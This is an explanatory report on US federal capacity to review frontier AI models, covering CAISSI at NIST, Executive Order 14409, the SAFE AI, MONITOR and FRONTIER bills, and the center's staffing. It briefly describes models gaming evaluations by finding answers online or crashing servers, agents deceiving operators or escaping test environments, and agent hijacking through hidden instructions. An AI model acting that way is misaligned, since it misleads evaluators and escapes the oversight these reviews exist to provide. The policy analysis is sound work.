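# Government capacity to review AI safety standards: staff, advisory committees and federal testing

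## What it takes for a government to review AI safety standards

To review AI safety standards, a public agency has to decide what the developer of a powerful AI model must measure, check the measurements and act if the results are bad. Governments have done similar work on medicines and aircraft for decades. In December 2026, the United States had only part of what it needed to do this for AI. The federal unit that tests AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. CAISSI evaluates models and writes guidance, but it has no power to make a developer follow the guidance or to keep a model off the market.

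### Models, evaluations and standards

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are hard to regulate. New models keep surpassing older ones, so a rule has to cover models that did not exist when the agency wrote it. The same model may also debug software, answer chemistry questions and look for vulnerabilities in a computer network, and its developer cannot list every use in advance.

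An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, including the analysis of the results. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a typical example. The American CAISI and the British AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a benchmark called ExploitBench. The model receives a software vulnerability and has to develop a complete working attack on it. The result is a success rate with a 95 percent confidence interval, which readers can compare with other models' rates.

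A success rate of this kind shows how often a model writes attacks under test conditions, but whether the model is dangerous to release depends partly on what attackers could already do without it. The extra ability a person gains from a model's help is called uplift. In November 2026, CAISSI announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) that a draft guideline on measuring uplift was open for comment.

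Scores can also mislead. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post on the center's research blog, Hamin and Edelman searched the center's old logs for cheating in agent evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many turns to solve a problem. Some models had found the answers on the internet. In at least 4.8 percent of the logs from an internal benchmark of security flaws, the model had succeeded by crashing the target server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the flaw under test. On two public benchmarks, each type of cheating appeared in between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of the logs. Even a few percent matters a good deal when a model scores close to a legal limit.

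A testing standard is a written specification of what someone must measure in a model, how, and what result counts as acceptable. Developers have no legal duty to follow a voluntary standard unless a law, rule or contract adopts it, but they face penalties or orders if they don't meet a binding one. CAISI's guidance is voluntary. Its January 2026 draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. None of the draft's three parts covers what score is good enough, so a developer could follow all of it and still release a dangerous model.

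Under a 1996 law, federal agencies must use standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of their own wherever practical, according to the US-EU High-Level Regulatory Cooperation Forum's *Report on the Use of Voluntary Standards in Support of Regulation* (2009). Such a body has to be open, balance the interests of its members and offer an appeals process. An agency can make a voluntary standard binding by citing it in a rule without reprinting it, a technique explained in NIST's *Standards Incorporated by Reference* (2016).

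### The six steps from a duty to an order

Review of a frontier model under a binding standard takes six steps, and each one needs something that an earlier step produced.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Duty in law | A problem that Congress wants an agency to handle | A statute that says whom the agency may regulate and what it may demand |
| Written standard | The statute, measurement research, existing voluntary standards | A text that fixes the test and the acceptable result |
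| Expert advice | A draft standard and the agency's questions | Recommendations, which the agency may normally reject |
| Test | The model, the standard, staff and computers | Scores, and logs of what the model did |
| Review of the result | Scores, logs, the developer's explanation | A finding on whether the model meets the standard |
| Order | The finding and a legal power to act on it | An instruction that the developer must obey |

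Take an invented company, Alder, that plans to release an invented frontier model, Heron.

Congress has to create the duty, because only Congress can make federal statutes. It can delegate the writing of detailed rules to an agency, as it has with the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency. The US-EU High-Level Regulatory Cooperation Forum notes that some of these statutes give the agency much more detailed instructions than others. Suppose Congress forbids the release of any frontier model that gives "substantial help" to people breaking into computers, and requires developers to submit their models for testing first. Alder now has a duty, but nobody can tell from the statute whether Heron breaches it.

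To set a standard, the agency publishes a proposed rule with its reasons and evidence, takes comments from anyone, and answers the significant ones when it issues the final rule, which has the force of law. Its draft sets 200 tasks, each requiring the model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A model that succeeds on more than 25 percent of them needs extra safeguards before release.

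While the draft is open, the agency consults a committee of outside experts, who object that 200 tasks are too few. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A model that solves 30 percent of 200 tasks has an interval of about 24 to 36 percent, which includes the limit of 25 percent. With 800 tasks, the interval shrinks to about 27 to 33 percent, entirely above the limit. The experts also warn that a model might pass a task by crashing the server. The agency raises the number of tasks to 800 but doesn't have time to address the second problem.

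For the test, Alder gives the agency access to Heron, and the agency's engineers run all 800 tasks. Heron succeeds on 240 of them, or 30 percent, which looks like a clear breach.

The reviewers then read the logs. In 38 of the 240 successes, Heron had crashed the server without exploiting the flaw, which is close to the rate that Hamin and Edelman found in real logs. Without those 38, Heron's rate is 25.25 percent, with an interval of roughly 22 to 28, and the clear breach becomes a borderline case. One reviewer might discard the crashes as invalid, while another might object that a model that takes servers down unasked is not reassuring. The standard has no rule for counting crashes because the agency skipped that question two steps earlier. The reviewers decide that Heron is over the limit with or without the crashes.

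The agency orders Alder to delay the release until it has added safeguards and Heron has passed a new test. Alder challenges the order in court, where its lawyers point out that the lower end of the interval is below 25 percent. The court may still uphold the order, but the agency will need staff who can explain to a judge why they counted as they did.

Real reviews are less orderly than this. An agency may consult experts before it drafts anything, and a new method of attack can force it to rewrite a standard it has just finished. Some reviews also lack steps. If the law imposes no duty, a government can still test a model and publish its findings, but a bad result does not lead to an order. Outsiders can offer little advice on a standard they cannot read. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and was still withholding the text from the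 public the next month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### NIST as a measurement agency

Congress founded the National Bureau of Standards in 1901 and renamed it NIST in 1988. NIST's *General Information* describes it as a "non-regulatory" agency with a mission to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness through measurement science, standards and technology. IEEE's short profile, *NIST*, adds that the agency does not regulate industries or enforce standards on them.

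NIST does not regulate mostly because Congress has not given it the authority to. Congress has given it other work, such as coordinating the standards needs of other agencies under the 1996 law on voluntary standards. The arrangement also has a practical argument in its favor, which is that a company may show more to a laboratory that cannot punish it. But the company can also stop cooperating at any time.

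NIST began testing software of this general kind in the late 1960s with automated fingerprint identification, and has since run hundreds of evaluations covering thousands of systems, according to its *SI measurement and evaluation*. Most of these evaluations measured accuracy and robustness. Testing whether a general-purpose model would help someone build a weapon is a different task, and experience with fingerprint matching is little preparation for it.

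NIST develops Federal Information Processing Standards for government computer systems when industry has no acceptable standard, and the Secretary of Commerce approves them. Many are mandatory for federal agencies, which can no longer waive them, and a federal information security law extends the duty to companies with government contracts, as NIST's *Compliance FAQs* explain. Other companies follow them by choice. Congress makes the standards compulsory, while NIST writes the technical text. A binding standard for frontier models could work the same way, with NIST writing it and another body enforcing it.

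### The founding, renaming and mission of CAISSI

NIST's AI unit began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, which also had no regulatory authority. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its British counterpart, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*.

On June 3, 2025, the Trump administration's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and remain within NIST, according to the advocacy group ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security." A week earlier, he had told an audience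 that people wanted somewhere to go to learn whether a model was safe, and added, "we're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

The center's latest name reflects a change in the government's vocabulary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in government use, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence." By October 12 the center was called CAISSI, according to the news agency report *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*) but left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being (Dickey, *AI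 by any other name?*). Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Outside government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the center tests the commercial models that companies sell now.

The official mission hardly changed with the name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit's own web page, repeats the 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" for "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of references to the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. CAISSI is to be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research, and it has six tasks:

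- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition
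- look for security vulnerabilities, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems
- coordinate evaluation methods and tests with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments

Of the six steps in Heron's case, this mission covers the test and much of the written standard, in voluntary form. CAISSI can also review results, but it has no binding limit to compare them with. The text imposes no duty on developers and contains no orders. The word "safety," which was in the unit's first name, does not appear in the six tasks.

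### Four kinds of capacity

When officials or critics ask whether the government has the capacity to review frontier models, they may mean any of four things, and an agency can be strong in one but very weak in another.

The most obvious requirement is people. Heron's case needed engineers to run the tasks, reviewers who could spot a false success in a log, and lawyers. Software can take over some of this work. Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search transcripts far faster than human readers could have, but someone still has to decide what counts as cheating.

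Money pays for those people and for the computers they use to run the tests. Even with funding, an agency needs time to find and hire skilled staff, and money cannot buy the other two kinds of capacity.

Access means being able to examine the model itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer has published its internal parameters. CAISI therefore needed nobody's consent to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that NIST lists among its 2026 assessments. For closed models, CAISI depends on voluntary agreements to do pre-deployment testing, which is evaluation before the developer releases a model or puts it to use. The government may therefore find it easier to examine a Chinese model already on the internet than an American one that is about to be released.

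Legal power is the authority to demand access, set limits and stop releases. Bills before Congress in late 2026 would grant some of this authority, but a larger budget for CAISSI would not.

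## The duties set by executive order and proposed in Congress

In early December 2026, no federal statute required developers to submit frontier models for testing before release. The Trump administration had arranged reviews through an executive order and an accord with six companies, both formally voluntary. Three proposals in Congress would make evaluation compulsory and let the government stop a release. They differ most over who should run the tests, which largely determines how many skilled staff the government would need.

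### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025 as a strategy for keeping the United States dominant in AI, according to Chiang's online summary. The plan recommends actions for federal agencies, including several for the newly renamed CAISI. The center was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Communist Party's positions. It was also to publish guidance for agencies that wanted to run their own evaluations, and to hold meetings at least twice a year where officials and researchers could compare methods.

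Other parts of the plan aimed to remove regulation. The Office of Management and Budget was to find rules that hinder AI development and revise or repeal them, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. It was also to work with agencies to consider a state's AI regulation when awarding funding. The plan put no duty on developers. It also provided no money, since only Congress can appropriate federal funds, so CAISI could carry out only the tasks its existing budget allowed.

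### The order of June 2, 2026

For months, administration officials dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in their attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking.

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Much of it concerns the defense of computer systems. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until August 1, to build a classified process for benchmarking AI models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers.

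The benchmarking process sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA, the intelligence agency responsible for codes and signals, decides which models exceed it after consulting other officials. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners," who receive it early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

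Suppose Alder, the invented developer of Heron, plans to give its model to a few power companies on March 1 and to the public in April. The government could get access on January 30, because the order's 30-day window comes before the release to partners. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes the window as 30 days before public release, but the public may have to wait more than 30 days after the government gets access.

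The length of the window was disputed. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A shorter window requires more staff. Work that ten evaluators could do in 90 days would take thirty evaluators to finish in 30, if they could divide it up. Some of it has to be done in sequence, because testers follow up on what they find.

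The order doesn't mention CAISI, although the center was already testing models. CAISI had recently announced new testing agreements, but it was told to take the announcement down while the White House worked on the order, a person familiar with the matter told Axios. The center could contribute only through consultation with the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, and BGR says this provision was added late. The order set aside no money for testing. Its one hiring provision expanded the recruitment of cybersecurity specialists through a federal program called the US Tech Force. This is of limited help to the center, which also needs people who can evaluate models for biological or chemical risks.

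The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside has the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. There are also no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for partners.

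Other agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration, also write the standards they apply. But the FDA publishes its rules, so a company can see which one it has failed to meet. The NSA's threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot check its decisions in this way. That makes the case for an independent assessor stronger than it would be for an ordinary regulator, although it would be hard to fit another reviewer into a 30-day window.

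### What developers have to do before a release

The order states that nothing in Section 3 authorizes the government to require a license or any other permission before a company releases a model. Based on the text alone, Alder could release Heron without telling the federal government.

The White House did not publish the framework, so it is harder to establish what happens in practice. Even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details shortly before a planned White House briefing, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. People familiar with the plans expected the framework to resemble existing evaluations. Companies that were not at the briefing would have to decide whether to join without being able to read it.

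The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the president has in effect created a licensing regime without authority from Congress. It says the administration decides what standards new models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, similarly remarks in passing that a bill requiring approval before release would formalize what the administration already does.

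These descriptions are compatible with the order's text. A company that sells to the government, or needs its goodwill on other matters, may not feel free to decline a voluntary review. But because the arrangement is informal, the developer has no published limit to design for and no deadline by which it can demand an answer. The government has no duty to test the next model and no clear legal basis for stopping a company that decides to go ahead.

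### The SI Force and the December 31 deadline

On September 29, President Trump signed both the order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" and a safety accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the accord contained promises but no dates. The dates came from the White House's AI task force, also known as the SI Force, whose chairs include the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The White House said that task force officials had met all six signatories, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. At the December 3 meeting, the two sides agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

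By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. Control standards and board reviews have deadlines in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Companies face no penalty for missing any of these deadlines.

Four weeks is very little time to find, vet and contract an auditor for work that few firms have done. The deadlines also come in an odd order. Auditors normally compare a company's practices with a standard, but the companies are to hire auditors in December and deal with control standards in January. The first audits may therefore have to rely on whatever the company and its auditor agree to examine.

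The accord requires little of federal staff because the companies find the auditors themselves. But officials who want to judge the quality of an audit will need people who could have carried it out, and the government has trouble recruiting them.

### The SAFE AI Act

Hashim and colleagues compare the three main proposals in Congress as they stood on December 4. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and would give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

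The SAFE AI Act would require the most government staff. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on November 19. They released the text as a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Legislators circulate a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three and the only one with bipartisan support.

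Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment, including models meant only for internal use. Internal use matters because a developer may rely on its best model for months, including to write code and run experiments, before customers see it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties.

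CAISSI could also make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into developing them, a power no American regulator has had over AI. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight." Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. To use these powers sensibly, it would need a way to measure capability growth from month to month, and staff who understand a developer's research well enough to notice when people have stopped directing it.

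The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability needs fewer federal staff than testing, because the injured party brings the case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a different policy blueprint, describes liability for severe harm as the part that gives a developer's other obligations consequences, and says the hardest part is turning the principle into a workable legal standard. Liability also applies only after the damage is done, and a company may be unable to pay for a very large disaster.

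Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, they would start at the beginning of 2029. Hashim and colleagues see this delay as the draft's biggest problem, given the pace of AI progress. Yet an agency starting from almost nothing could easily need all 18 months to write standards and recruit evaluators. In the meantime, the secretary could stop a model but might have little evidence for the decision, unless companies kept cooperating with CAISSI voluntarily.

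### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 as part of what his office called a major AI safety package, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would do the testing. These are private evaluators that the government licenses or approves to check compliance in its place.

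If the government only has the power to block a release, a model goes out when an overworked agency doesn't act in time, but under licensing the model waits until someone has reviewed the application. Companies would have a good reason to want a licensing agency well staffed, because every vacant post could delay a release by weeks. They would also press it to approve models quickly, and an agency without enough experts might give in and approve models it has not understood.

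### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has changed a good deal since the summer. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the draft's frontier oversight section as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23, with four more sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

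The July bill defines a frontier model by the amount of computation in its training, with a limit of 10²⁶ operations, as Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains. The count includes the original training run and any substantial modification afterwards. A common approximation for the number of operations is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, which is just over the limit. Above this there are two higher tiers, for "large" and "very large" developers, which depend on how much a company and its affiliates spent on AI development over the previous 36 months.

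A developer can work out in advance whether a limit on training computation will apply to it, and the regulator needs only records of the training run to check. But computation is a rough guide to danger, since better methods can produce an equally capable model with less of it. The NSA's classified threshold under the June order depends on what a model can do, which is closer to the risk, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules cover it.

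Trahan's revised version relies on independent verification organizations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three. Unlike H.R. 9925, it does not have Obernolte as a formal sponsor, although Trahan says she is still talking to him. The revised bill also leaves stronger state laws in place. In July, by contrast, Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, presented uniform federal standards as an alternative to different rules in fifty states (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

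Preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, matters more if the federal agency is weak. If Congress overrides a state's rules and the new regulator then fails to hire enough people, developers face less oversight than before. A slow start by the regulator would do less harm if state laws stayed in force. Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance.

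### Who would do what

| | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who can block a release | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA director, with a classified threshold | Federal agencies, with the developer's consent | No one, by the text of the order | Framework finished by August 1, 2026; up to 30 days of access |
| SI Force accord | Control standards still to come | Auditors that the companies hire | No one | Auditors by December 31, 2026; standards and board reviews in January |
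| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce, through its approval system | Independent verification organizations | The government, by withholding approval | Introduced December 3, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organizations | The government | Revises a bill of July 23, 2026 |

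Because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Those companies could still release many models and updates in a year, and evaluators stationed inside them would also have to follow internal deployments. The institute adds that mandatory evaluations by CAISI would not carry real force until the center had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

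Staff and money get much less attention than powers. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer gave no staffing or budget figures when they announced their outline, and Hashim and colleagues do not compare the three proposals on either point. Even if a statute creates a regulator, Congress usually has to fund it through a separate appropriations law, and it can provide less than the regulator's supporters had in mind. A new duty also adds work without bringing in anyone to do it, unless a law lets the agency pay more or recruit faster than ordinary federal rules allow.

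### Cantwell's framework and the Young bill

Several other proposals would give new work to NIST or its AI center, CAISI. Senator Todd Young's bill, S. 3952, would write the center into law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The bill would place no new obligations on developers, but it would make the center somewhat more secure. The Commerce Secretary was able to change the center's name and mission by announcement in 2025, but a later secretary could not simply close an office that a statute requires.

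Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, co-sponsored Young's bill, but by October 7 she wanted legislation to do much more. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles for legislation but no bill text. NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, with stricter review for models that have dangerous capabilities or can improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls. The standards would also have to cover open-source models. The government and private groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers comply.

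An aide to the committee told Roll Call that the testing could be divided by expertise. Tests of whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise, while outside testers may know more about agents that deceive their operators or escape from test environments. The government would then not have to hire experts in every subject. Someone would still have to combine the results into one judgment about a model, especially if a public and a private tester disagreed.

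Cantwell did not specify how her principles would be enforced, but the aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties as possibilities. The principles matter more than their lack of legal text suggests, because Cantwell could return as the committee's chair when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

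### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its frontier models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

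Under Anthropic's proposed bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* adds that the Commerce Department would effectively become the only agency able to stop a model.

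A limit of this kind is much harder to apply than the 25 percent limit on Heron's test score. Under Anthropic's draft, the agency would have to estimate the damage from Heron's release, which is roughly the number of attackers who use it, times the extra successful attacks each one carries out, times the average loss per attack. If 500 attackers each carry out two extra attacks, at an average loss of $1.5 million, the damage is $1.5 billion and the government can act, but with 300 attackers it falls to $900 million and the government cannot. A benchmark doesn't provide any of these numbers, so the agency would need economists and intelligence analysts as well as engineers, and the developer's lawyers could dispute every estimate.

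Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" that the company had openly advocated since June. A high threshold for blocking models protects developers from an agency that acts on thin evidence or for political reasons. But it also requires the strongest proof before anyone has used the model, when evidence is hardest to get.

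### Arguments for voluntary and binding standards

In the June order, the administration says it is avoiding mandates because overly burdensome regulation would stifle innovation. The federal government had also opposed state rules out of concern about a chilling effect on AI development, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Obernolte's office similarly argues for limiting obligations to companies with very large AI budgets, so that smaller ones can spend their time on new technology instead of paperwork.

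Speed is a better argument. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, said that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so "freezing" rules in place will not work. In the same statement, carried by Capitol Releases, he recommends a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. His worry is reasonable, because in Heron's case, adding the missing rule on server crashes to a binding standard could mean another round of proposals, comments and lawsuits. With a voluntary guideline, NIST could publish a new version and evaluators could start using it the same week.

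Opponents of the voluntary approach doubt that companies will follow guidance when it is against their interests. In a letter to the Senate that ARI (2026) published on September 16, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that lets states go further. The signatories cited whistleblowers' accounts and a summer of incidents with AI agents, and argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose.

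Two days earlier, news had come out about a Senate bill under negotiation. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would legally require AI companies to take reasonable precautions against harm (a duty of care) and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. In its letter, the coalition warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal standards. It did not name an agency to do the testing or ask for money to staff one, although its demands would need both.

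The two camps are closer on some points than their language suggests. CSIS sees an emerging consensus that developers should write, follow and publish safety frameworks. Congress could make this compulsory and leave the technical tests in guidance that NIST can revise quickly. A regulator would then need fewer people to write rules, but it would still have to judge whether each company's framework was good enough and whether the company was following it. Because companies write their frameworks in different ways, reviewers might need more expertise than they would with a single federal test.

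## The federal testing center today: staff, budget and chain of command

Several proposals in Congress would give new work to CAISSI, which probably had fewer than fifty employees in late 2026. It had about $10 million a year, no permanent director and no staff openings on its recruitment page. It was also unclear who directed the center, because White House officials had begun to direct its work while it was still formally part of NIST.

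### Headcount

NIST's recruitment page, *Careers at CAISI*, describes the center's teams as small but gives no number. The best available comparison is with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has more than three times as many staff, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer. UK AISI has more than 100 technical employees, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. If UK AISI had 150 staff in total, CAISI would have fewer than 50.

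The budget allows a second estimate. The Institute for Progress, a think tank usually called IFP, puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. This assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 for benefits and overhead. The number of people the center can afford is then at most

$10 million ÷ $350,000 ≈ 29

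or about 43 with the $15 million it had in 2026. Computers and contractors also cost money, which lowers the number. Junior staff are cheaper, which raises it. Thirty or forty people would fit both estimates, but neither is a count.

Transformer reports that many people consider the center's staff some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and mentions Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. In a unit this small, though, a whole subject, such as biological risks, may depend on one or two specialists. If they left, the center could lose much of its ability to test for those risks.

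### The six teams

The Frontier Assessment team has the broadest job. It works with developers to evaluate models before release, compares American models with foreign ones and briefs officials on its findings. It also builds software for running large evaluations quickly and looks for ways to measure partial progress on tasks that a model cannot yet finish.

Two other teams focus on specific dangers. The Cyber team measures how well models find vulnerabilities and write attacks, with automated tests and with people assisting. The Chem/Bio team creates benchmarks for models that predict or design biological molecules and works out what the results mean for national security.

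The Agent Security team attacks AI agents to learn how to protect them. In agent hijacking, for instance, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email that the agent will read. The Applied Systems team studies how people use AI in real work and checks whether benchmarks measure what their designers intended. The Partnerships team manages the agreements with developers and universities, writes guidelines, and works with the rest of NIST on voluntary standards.

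Split evenly, 36 people would give each team six, or fewer after subtracting managers and support staff. Six people can run a set of prepared tests on a new model, but they would find it much harder to test several models at once while also designing the next tests and writing guidelines. The center has no legal or enforcement team, which makes sense for a unit without powers, but a new regulator would have to create one.

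### From a call for experts to a hiring stop

On December 19, 2025, NIST announced that it would bring in experts to help the center with the AI Action Plan, through federal jobs, guest researcher posts and work with nonprofits. The center wanted software engineers, AI researchers, structural biologists, and experts in cybersecurity and biosecurity. Smith (2026) was still publicizing the call in March, in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. The center had seventeen assignments under the plan, perhaps about one for every two employees.

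According to NIST, candidates for one research scientist post had to apply through the government's general jobs website, where reviewers would read only the first two pages of a résumé. Employees must also be US citizens and normally work in person in Washington or San Francisco, which rules out many people in a field that recruits worldwide.

By September 30, 2026, the recruitment page listed all six teams as "not hiring at this time." The only remaining way to join was a research fellowship with the Applied Systems team, run through the National Academies, with application rounds in February and August.

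NIST gives no reason for the hiring stop. The September 30 update came on the last day of the federal fiscal year, when an agency may not know how much it can spend on salaries in the next one. It also came the day after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence," so it may have changed only the wording, and the hiring stop may be older. The center was not replacing people through ordinary hiring while Congress was considering whether to give it more work.

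### The budget

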